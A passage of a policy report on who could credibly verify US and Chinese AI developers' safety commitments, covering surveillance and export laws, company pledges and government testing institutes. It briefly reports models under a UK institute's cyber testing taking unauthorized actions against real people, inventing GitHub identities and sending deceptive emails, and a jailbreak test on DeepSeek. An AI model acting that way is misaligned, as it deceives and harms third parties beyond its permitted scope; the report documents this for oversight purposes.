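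The Counter-Espionage Law, which China revised in 2023, carries greater personal risk. In China Daily's English text, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the definition of espionage includes stealing, spying out, or illegally buying or providing state secrets, intelligence, or other "document, data, material or article" related to national security. That wording could cover some of what an evaluator would ask about, such as undisclosed software flaws in a training set. State security officers may inspect electronic devices and demand evidence. People they penalize can seek administrative review and then sue, but an evaluator would want to know beforehand which questions were safe to ask.

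In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering some models, agents and computing clusters. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and does not restrict foreigners who use a model through a website or programming interface. These exemptions help users more than they help an attestor, because an attestor mostly needs what the developer did not publish.

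American export law restricts disclosing technology as well as shipping it. *§ 734.13 Export*, a rule of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country of nationality. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15*, a release can be an inspection that reveals the technology or a conversation that conveys it. Permanent residents and some protected groups are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

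An American developer could therefore need a license before letting a Chinese inspector read its controlled source code in San Francisco. It could also need one if the reader were a Chinese citizen on a work visa at an American evaluator. The rule applies only to controlled technology, so an inspector could see many safety records without a license. But someone would first have to determine which material is controlled, and a developer reluctant to open its files could prolong that.

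Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required data centers that use advanced chips to have a license to provide "significant" computing to or for companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. An attestor might be computing "for" a Chinese developer if it reran part of that developer's training in Malaysia to check whether the published weights came from the cleaned data. A few short tests would probably not count as significant, but a long rerun might.

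### An American evaluator in Moonshot's office

Suppose Moonshot invites an American nonprofit to check its claim that it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The nonprofit sends four evaluators to Moonshot's Beijing office for three months with AAL-2 access, which in this case includes the unpublished build.

| What the evaluators want | What could stop Moonshot from providing it | How American officials could get it later |
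|---|---|---|
| The published weights | Very little, since anyone can download them | No order needed |
| The build trained without the removal | The October export controls, if the final list covers it | A subpoena or warrant for any copy taken home |
| Samples of the removed data | The Counter-Espionage Law, if the material bears on national security | A Section 702 directive for samples that Moonshot's staff emailed, or a warrant |
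| Training logs | The October export controls, if the logs reveal listed technology | A subpoena or warrant, most likely in a case about banned chips |
| Staff interviews | The Counter-Espionage Law and secrecy rules | A subpoena for notes, or for the evaluators' testimony |

Before the evaluators traveled to Beijing, Moonshot would have to find out whether the unpublished build and its filtering method were on the export list, and whether showing them to foreigners there counted as exporting them. It might well count, because China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers a Chinese company supplying controlled items to foreign organizations as well as shipments across the border. The evaluators would also have to check with American officials, because they might need an export license of their own if they used controlled American software to search the data or explained controlled methods to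 Moonshot's engineers.

In Beijing, the evaluators would depend on Chinese organizations for almost everything, including the network, the interpreter and the machines that held the data. An intelligence agency could ask any of them for help under Article 14. It could also tell Moonshot to leave certain records out of the samples, perhaps because they concerned a government customer. The report would then be misleading even though nobody had pressured the evaluators.

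American law would matter more once the evaluators flew home. If the engineers had emailed them samples, an agency with a foreign intelligence purpose could target the engineers' addresses, and the directive would probably go to the evaluators' email company instead of the evaluators. The government could then read the files without the nonprofit ever finding out, even if the nonprofit kept every promise it had made to Moonshot.

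Training logs would be the most dangerous records for the evaluators to take home. Moonshot would show them to prove which data went into which run, but such logs often record the hardware as well. A prosecutor investigating the White House's accusation about banned Nvidia chips could seek a warrant for the nonprofit's cloud storage, and the cloud company would have to comply even if the server was in another country. The evaluators would then have supplied evidence about chips, though they came to check a promise about hacking. Moonshot's lawyers would foresee this from the start, and so would the Chinese officials deciding whether to approve the visit.

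If Moonshot had a contractual right to redact confidential material from the published report, Chinese officials could also pressure the company to use that right. The American reader would see a blacked-out paragraph and not know whether it hid a trade secret or a failed check.

An American developer that admitted a Chinese evaluator would first have to comply with the deemed export rule, and would then worry that Chinese intelligence could demand the evaluator's notes.

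### How much secret use to expect

None of these governments is known to have used these powers to obtain an AI evaluator's files or change its findings, and they may have little reason to. An agency that wants Moonshot's secrets can try to hack Moonshot, which would yield far more than an evaluator's samples. Section 702 also requires a foreign target and an intelligence purpose. A government that raided the one organization both sides had agreed to admit would also destroy an arrangement it might want itself.

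Secret orders are supposed to leave no public record, which weakens this objection. If every gag order worked, outsiders would see no cases whether there had been none or 50. But some gag orders fail. Apple's order became public within weeks, and Yahoo's resistance came out eventually. The lack of any known case involving an AI evaluator is therefore some evidence that such orders are uncommon, but it is weak evidence because outside auditing of AI developers is new and few evaluators have held anything an intelligence agency would want.

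A small risk of state interference matters more to the developer being examined than to the rival reading the report. The rival can tolerate a slim chance that a state has tampered with the report, since in the earlier calculation even a 10% chance of a controlled attestor barely lowered the reader's confidence. The examined developer, however, can't take back a secret once it leaks. If each audit carries a 2% chance that a foreign government will obtain the files, ten audits carry a chance of about 18%. A company that spent billions of dollars developing its training methods might refuse to be audited because of that risk alone.

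Between two American developers, the objection is mostly right. Their government can already compel either of them, and regulators may acquire further powers to do so, so an American attestor adds little to what the government can obtain. To reject such an attestor on these grounds, OpenAI would have to believe that the government would take Anthropic's secrets from it and pass them to a competitor, or suppress a bad result as a favour, and both are unlikely. Between an American and a Chinese developer, the reply is stronger, because an attestor from the other country gives a hostile government a new legal route to the developer's files. The developer can't be expected to rely on that government's restraint when it has no way to observe it.

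### Contracts, split custody and holding no data

A contract can oblige the attestor to contest every order, to tell the developer about an order as soon as the law allows, and to keep the files away from cloud companies. The attestor can also state every month that it has received no secret orders, for as long as that is true, so that a missing statement serves as a warning. But no contract can override a valid order, and suing afterwards may be hopeless. Section 702 bars any lawsuit against a provider for complying with a directive, so a Chinese developer could not recover damages in an American court.

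Split custody makes a government order less useful. The attestor encrypts its working files and divides the key between organizations in different countries, such as the United States and China, so that neither can read the files alone. An American order would then produce only half the key. If there were a third holder and any two could unlock the files, the work could continue when one refused, but two cooperating governments could open everything. An American and a British holder would therefore offer a Chinese developer very little protection. Cryptography alone doesn't remove the risk, because evaluators have to read the material at some point, and a government can serve an order on whoever is reading it.

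A stronger protection is for the attestor to hold no data. Its evaluators work on the developer's machines in the developer's building and leave with only a finding. This approach worked for the messaging service Signal. When a grand jury subpoenaed it in October 2026, it handed over only when an account was created and when it last connected, because it had nothing else, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes. However, a court can order evaluators to testify about what they remember. A technical capability notice might also require a British attestor that holds no data to build a system that gives officials access in the future.

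Keeping no documents also weakens the attestor's report. The attestor has no documents to defend a failing result if the developer disputes it, and it can't check what it missed if a whistleblower contradicts a passing one. Storing a copy in the developer's building would help, provided that the attestor had put a tamper-evident seal on it and the developer's government didn't interfere with it.

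None of these measures helps if the law forbids the developer to show the material to an evaluator. Even an international organization with treaty immunity for its own files would need the host government to let it in. The Moonshot audit would need Chinese permission to see the build, the data and the logs, and perhaps an American license for the evaluators' tools. The developers would do well to ask both governments before debating which attestor to hire, since a refusal from either could rule out most of the candidates.

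## What American and Chinese developers have said about outside checks

Even if both governments allowed an audit, the developer would still have to agree to it. Nearly all public statements by American and Chinese developers about outside checks are promises to undergo testing. A developer that promised to let a rival rely on the result would also have to accept an attestor the rival trusts, agree with the rival on exactly what the attestor will check, and let the rival learn the result even when it is embarrassing.

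### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list saved that day shows 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (GitHub user akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). A week later the total had passed 1,300 (Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The signers came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller companies such as Thinking Machines (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026).

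The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated AI development, AI systems design and train their own successors, and pacing it means deliberately slowing it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted not a pause but the option of one, with a third party's support.

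Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes the request's signers as saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone, so a slowdown would need some kind of attestor. But the request names no inspector, and signing it did not oblige anyone to admit one.

The signatories are also individuals rather than companies. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so his signature is close to a corporate endorsement. Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, have less authority over what their employers would agree to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the day after publication that the company had helped shape the wording.

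The company heads disagreed on who should do the checking. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* sets out their positions that July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing". Altman wanted the government, rather than any one company, to control the tools for slowing down and decide whether to use them.

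### Two pledges on embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These are outside assessors who work inside the developer. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, which is attestation in the full sense. They would also report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model.

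Amodei bases his case for outsiders on the limits of a company's own reports. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but, as he wrote in a passage quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He also called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, so he clearly expected people outside Anthropic to rely on the evaluators' findings.

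Other American developers might eventually be among those people. In the second step of Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. If OpenAI accepted such a limit, it could use an evaluator's report on Anthropic to decide whether to keep to the limit. Amodei warned that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. His commitment on evaluators did not depend on this coordination, so Anthropic could carry it out quickly, but OpenAI had no say in which evaluators Anthropic admitted or what they would check.

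Altman replied within hours, calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and adding that "we will do the same", in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). The two companies had made matching public pledges but had no agreement with each other. If OpenAI had dropped its evaluators, it would have broken its word to the public, but Anthropic would have had nothing to enforce.

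Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR can impose none. That is a good objection if the aim is to make Anthropic behave, but it matters less to a rival deciding whether to keep its side of a bargain, because the rival can respond to a bad report by dropping its promise. The rival does need to know when the developer withholds something, though. Unlike a bank supervisor, a private evaluator can't compel a developer to hand over documents, and it can complain about a refusal only if its contract allows it to.

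Amodei has since moved some way towards Karpf's position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed five principles for American legislation, one of which would put embedded evaluators into law. The others cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of frontier AI development.

By August 2025, some American developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had already made a more formal promise by signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter requires independent external evaluators to test the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Meta refused to sign, and the European Commission's list of signatories that month included no Chinese developer. Signatories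 send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, not to each other, so this too is a promise to undergo testing.

### What American developers say about China

Amodei's third step is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard compliance would be to verify. This step is between governments, and he did not offer to let a Chinese developer rely on what Anthropic's evaluators found.

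Amodei also said that, without a deal, any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, according to a passage quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If American companies slowed by more than that, he argued, projects linked to the party would pull ahead. An attestor between the two countries therefore becomes necessary when American companies want to slow by more than their lead. With a six-month lead, for example, they could give up some of it without any promise from China, but to slow by a year they would need a Chinese promise and somebody to check it.

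In the November essay, Anthropic's CEO called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On 7 December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are compatible if he thinks that nobody can currently verify such a freeze. He was more optimistic about a smaller agreement. Shultz reports that he told CBS News the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons.

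Anthropic also treats Chinese developers as adversaries. In Senate testimony setting out the company's views, Chhabra (2025) accused Chinese labs of extracting American companies' trade secrets through distillation, which means training a smaller model to mimic a larger one. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic urged American policymakers to tighten controls on the computing power available to Chinese labs and to disrupt their distillation. Anthropic would therefore be slow to accept an evaluator with Chinese ties, and Chinese developers would find it hard to trust the neutrality of an arrangement designed by a company lobbying to restrict their access to computing power.

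The reaction in Beijing to the September essay confirmed this. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Four days later, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, concluded that the executives' real motive was to keep control of the market, since their companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares.

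None of these critics speaks for a Chinese developer. According to Stan, they complained mostly about chips, the American lead and Anthropic's motives, not about placing evaluators inside companies. Altman's reply did not mention China, so the same proposal from him might have drawn milder criticism.

### What Chinese developers have signed

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were the first international promise to include a Chinese developer. Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese frontier company to sign, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also signed.

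The commitments are loosely worded on outside checks. When assessing risks, companies should consider external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent third-party evaluators or their home governments. They must also explain "how, if at all," outsiders help judge whether they follow their own safety frameworks, but a company can meet this requirement by explaining that no outsiders are involved. The commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, so neither OpenAI nor Zhipu agreed to let an institute from the other's country test its models.

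In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic counterpart called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance led the effort under the industry ministry's guidance, and a ministry think tank announced it. Singer found strong similarities with the Seoul text, including some identical language. The companies promised to look for severe threats through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to set up internal safety structures. A company can red-team its models with its own staff, and it can be open with the public or the government without letting an examiner see its records.

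At Seoul, the companies undertook to set thresholds of unacceptable risk and to say what they would do if a model reached one. Singer describes the Chinese text as stronger on the security of data and infrastructure, and it has a specific line on safety measures for open-source releases. An attestor could check a promise not to release a model that crosses a threshold, provided the threshold is specific enough, but a promise to take appropriate measures would first need to be defined in much more detail.

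The Chinese commitments may nevertheless matter more in China than voluntary promises do in the United States. Singer says the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the 2024 commitments also become the basis for rules, the body that checks compliance will probably be Chinese and answer to the Chinese government, so its checks would do little to persuade an American rival.

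### The testing that Chinese law already requires

Chinese developers already undergo more compulsory testing than their public statements might suggest. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have required companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers ordinary chatbots. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

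Technical guidance from 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, describes the assessment. The assessor has people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The assessor also asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. The assessor uses separate questions to check that the model refuses what it should without refusing too much else. The company, which may do the assessment itself or hire a third party, submits the results with its filing. Officials can also run their own tests.

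Most of the 31 listed risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The 2024 guidance also told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it set no passing score for any of these. A developer could therefore complete a chatbot's filing without anyone measuring how well the chatbot writes exploits.

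The state can also demand much more than the filing. Under Article 19 of the measures, officials inspecting a company can require it to explain the source, scale and types of its training data and how its algorithm works. They must keep trade secrets confidential. This is fairly close to the access needed to check Moonshot's claim about removing cyberattack material. But the officials don't have to report to a foreign competitor, and an American developer would doubt a favorable report anyway.

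The measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. The existing system would therefore not cover a promise about unreleased models, and a slowdown would mostly concern such models.

### What Chinese developers publish about their tests

Chinese developers publish little of this testing. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Only 31 of the models had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and nine of those 31 had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813.

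These figures show only what the companies published, and SemiAnalysis acknowledged that they could have tested in private. The filing rules make it nearly certain that some of them did. The total of 857 models must also include many minor versions that few developers anywhere would document separately, since nine companies cannot have launched that many flagship models. Still, a rival cannot rely on a result it never sees, and nine results at launch in almost six years is a poor starting point for an agreement that depends on reporting.

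DeepSeek has gone further than most developers in accepting outside review. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published the company's paper on its R1 model after outside experts had reviewed it, and the published version included safety tests. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reported better results when it added a separate system to filter risky exchanges. So the company submitted its safety claims to reviewers it did not choose, at a foreign journal, and published an unflattering result. But the reviewers judged only the manuscript and had no authority to inspect the records behind it at DeepSeek's offices.

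Moonshot's announcement about Kimi K3.1 Pro described a change to the training data and gave scores with and without it. That is about as much as a company can disclose about such a change without letting outsiders check it. By publishing their weights, Moonshot and other Chinese developers also accept, in effect, that foreigners will test their finished models, so they are often more open to such testing than American developers of closed models.

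### Dong's proposal for replicable tests

The most direct Chinese argument for third-party checks comes from Dong, a scholar who speaks for no developer. In August 2026, Dong proposed that third parties run replicable tests of a model's most worrying abilities before its release, including writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge and deceiving people. Dong argues that these tests would turn safety spending, which companies now see as a cost of doubtful value, into an investment whose value they could demonstrate.

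Replicable tests would reduce the need for a neutral attestor. If a Chinese and an American laboratory run the same test on the same model and get the same score, neither side has to trust the other's laboratory. This is easy with an open-weight model if the test is also available, but Moonshot's in-house hacking test is not. Publishing a test's tasks, however, could allow a developer to train its next model on them.

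Promises about training are harder to check this way. An outsider would have to repeat the training, which for a frontier model would be enormously expensive and would reveal most of the developer's methods. Dong proposes keeping tamper-evident records and using cryptography that can prove something happened without exposing the model's weights or data. These records mainly show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, so they would be more useful for checking a promise about how a company uses its models than one about what it left out of a dataset.

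Dong would include scientists from Europe and Singapore among those designing these checks. The scientists would decide which abilities to test and what evidence to require before a model's release. That would at least answer the complaint that American institutions write the standards for American products, but it would not settle who gets to see a company's records when a score alone is not enough.

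### How far to trust a public statement

No American or Chinese developer is publicly known to have agreed to let a competitor in the other country rely on an attestor's report about the developer, or to have offered such a competitor a say in choosing the attestor.

The existing statements are weak evidence of what a company would sign, as Altman's pledge of employee-like access shows. On 16 November, nine weeks after he made it, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups. Safety researchers complained that the access was much narrower than he had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that the company presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's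 pledge. OpenAI did let outsiders in, and Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators too. A reader could infer from the pledge that OpenAI would probably admit somebody, but could infer very little about the terms, which would matter most to a rival.

Such statements are also easy to make, so they are weak evidence that a company would accept binding checks. Suppose that 90% of the companies willing to sign a binding agreement would publicly praise outside checks, and that 60% of the unwilling ones would too, because praise pleases customers and employees. A reader who thought a company was 50% likely to be willing should raise that estimate only to 60% after hearing the praise. Statements that depend on the other side acting first carry even less risk for the speaker. An American executive who offers to pause if China verifiably does the same risks almost nothing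 while there is no way to verify a Chinese pause, even if the offer is sincere.

Silence from a Chinese developer is just as hard to interpret. A company in Beijing has little to gain from endorsing a plan that its commerce ministry has condemned, and offering records to foreign evaluators could get it into legal trouble. The organizers of the Seoul summit approached several Chinese companies beforehand, and Singer cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed a similar text that had a Chinese sponsor. An American developer that wants to know whether Moonshot or DeepSeek would accept an attestor might learn more by having a Chinese institution privately show them a draft contract than by reading anything either company has published.

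## Government AI safety institutes as attestors

Since 2024, American developers have let government AI safety institutes test some of their models before release. These institutes take no fees from the companies they test, and their staff can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. But a foreign rival would see such an institute as an arm of another state, and even a domestic rival might worry that the current government favors some companies over others.

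### The American center's access to models

The American institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

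Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with CAISI since August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so CAISI's testers can tell whether a model is unable to do a task or its safeguards are blocking the request, which customers of Claude Opus 4.7 can't do. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies may take part.

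This access is good for measuring what a model can do. Checking a promise about training data would require more access, because the agreements NIST describes cover models and research, not a company's training records. The center also can't compel access. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July that neither the developers nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to the center.

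### The June order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models before release. The order calls for a classified process to measure cyber abilities and rules out compulsory licensing, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies could submit a model up to 30 days before its release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and others reviewed a draft of the rules in Washington on 4 August. The administration did not plan to publish the rules, and it later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information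 on AI Testing Framework*.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but defines neither term. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models qualify, and officials from several agencies then review them. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most.

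A developer can't rely on a rival's pass if it doesn't know the standard. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least seen a draft, so each has some idea of what the other's review would involve. Smaller American companies and all Chinese companies would have to guess.

One reported provision could still help rivals. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit its use by the developer's own employees. If developers had promised not to use an unreleased model to build its successor, the log would be useful evidence that they kept the promise, but only for the last 30 days before launch, and only if no other copy was in use. Companies were told to submit nearly finished models, so they could use a model internally for months before the log began.

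### Who directs the center

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Between the two departures, the administration told the center to pause its public reports while it implemented the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was not complete, since NIST published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in late July.

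In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story feared that the center might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it money and influence.

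No case of an altered finding is publicly known, but findings have been delayed and withheld. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the center tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. A rival relying on the center would face the same problem, because the government could withhold a report that showed a breach. An agreement would need a fixed publication date, after which the rival could treat a missing report as a failing result.

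### What the center has published about Chinese models

The center first published work on a Chinese developer, DeepSeek, in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that the center had built with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When tested with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

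The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to study Chinese models.

Later reports were more restrained. In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* judged Moonshot's model the most capable yet from China, though still behind leading American ones. The model scored 93.1% on a mathematics test on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8%. In a test of censorship, it agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

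When the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it first reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. NIST says the aim was to rule out mistakes in the setup, but the result was that an American government body confirmed a Chinese developer's published figure. Overall, the center found that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The British institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for recent open models, including V4 Pro, in a passage quoted in Clark (2026), *Import AI 465*. The British estimate covers only cyber skills, so the difference doesn't show that either institute slanted its results.

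The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together. One test gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading American models used an average of 20 of these flaws to take full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did not succeed with any. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished one attempt in ten. NIST cautioned that the overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability came from a single benchmark and that the simulated network had no active defenders.

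The Chinese government has complained publicly more about other American accusations than about these scores. Four days after the Kimi K3 results, the commerce ministry told Washington to stop its "smearing and sanction threats", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms*. In September it rejected American findings that Chinese companies had distilled American models on an industrial scale, saying Washington was politicizing a normal practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

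### Why Moonshot would not admit the center

Readers in Washington would believe the American center if it cleared Moonshot, since nobody in charge of the center wants to help the company. But the center can't check Moonshot's records unless Moonshot gives it access.

Moonshot would be opening its files to people who want to restrict its business. Kratsios, who is due to supervise the center's transferred officials, has said that the company used restricted chips and distilled an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. Just Security's article argues that American tests should supply the technical basis for barring American firms from hosting Chinese models. A change of president might not help much. Khanna (2026), a Democrat in Congress, called China "our main strategic competitor" in a letter to Lutnick and complained that the center had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda in Chinese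 models.

A government institute that treats a company as a strategic competitor can still credibly test that company's open-weight models, because anyone who doubts the scores can run comparable tests. It can't credibly attest to the company's private records, because the company would have to trust it to keep them confidential and outsiders would have to accept its findings without being able to check them.

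### The British institute as a guest in American labs

American developers let the UK AI Security Institute test their models, although it has no legal power over them. When it assessed Kimi K3 with the American center, the two institutes also ran closed American models with their safeguards disabled. NIST reports that the most capable of these completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack. So a government body from one country can test another country's most dangerous models and publish an alarming result, at least when the two countries are allies.

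But the institutes did not name those American models, so no developer had much reason to object. A rival would learn more about the institute's independence from a case where it contradicted a developer.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American center found. Funding probably explains part of this difference. The American center receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press estimates is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the British budget at nearly six times the American one because it also counts part of a loan as funding for the American center.

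The British institute is well funded but has still made mistakes. Nolan reports that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, two American models that the institute had connected to the internet took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The models invented GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails. Before handing over such a model, a developer would want to know that an attestor could contain it.

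### China's network of institutes

China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in February 2025, links existing organizations such as Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and an industry ministry think tank. At first it mainly represented China in discussions abroad and ran no testing program. Some of its members test models, though, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has published risk evaluations of Chinese and American models.

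The association's members also build models. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops the Intern family, so Moonshot might hesitate to show it a training dataset even though both are Chinese. The association also has no power to inspect companies, while regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration of China do, under the rules for generative AI services. An attestor for Chinese developers would probably have to combine the association's scientists with a regulator's authority, but Americans would then see it as more loyal to China.

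### The EU AI Office's legal powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information and model access that the other institutes have to request. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers are based, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can require documents and information from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

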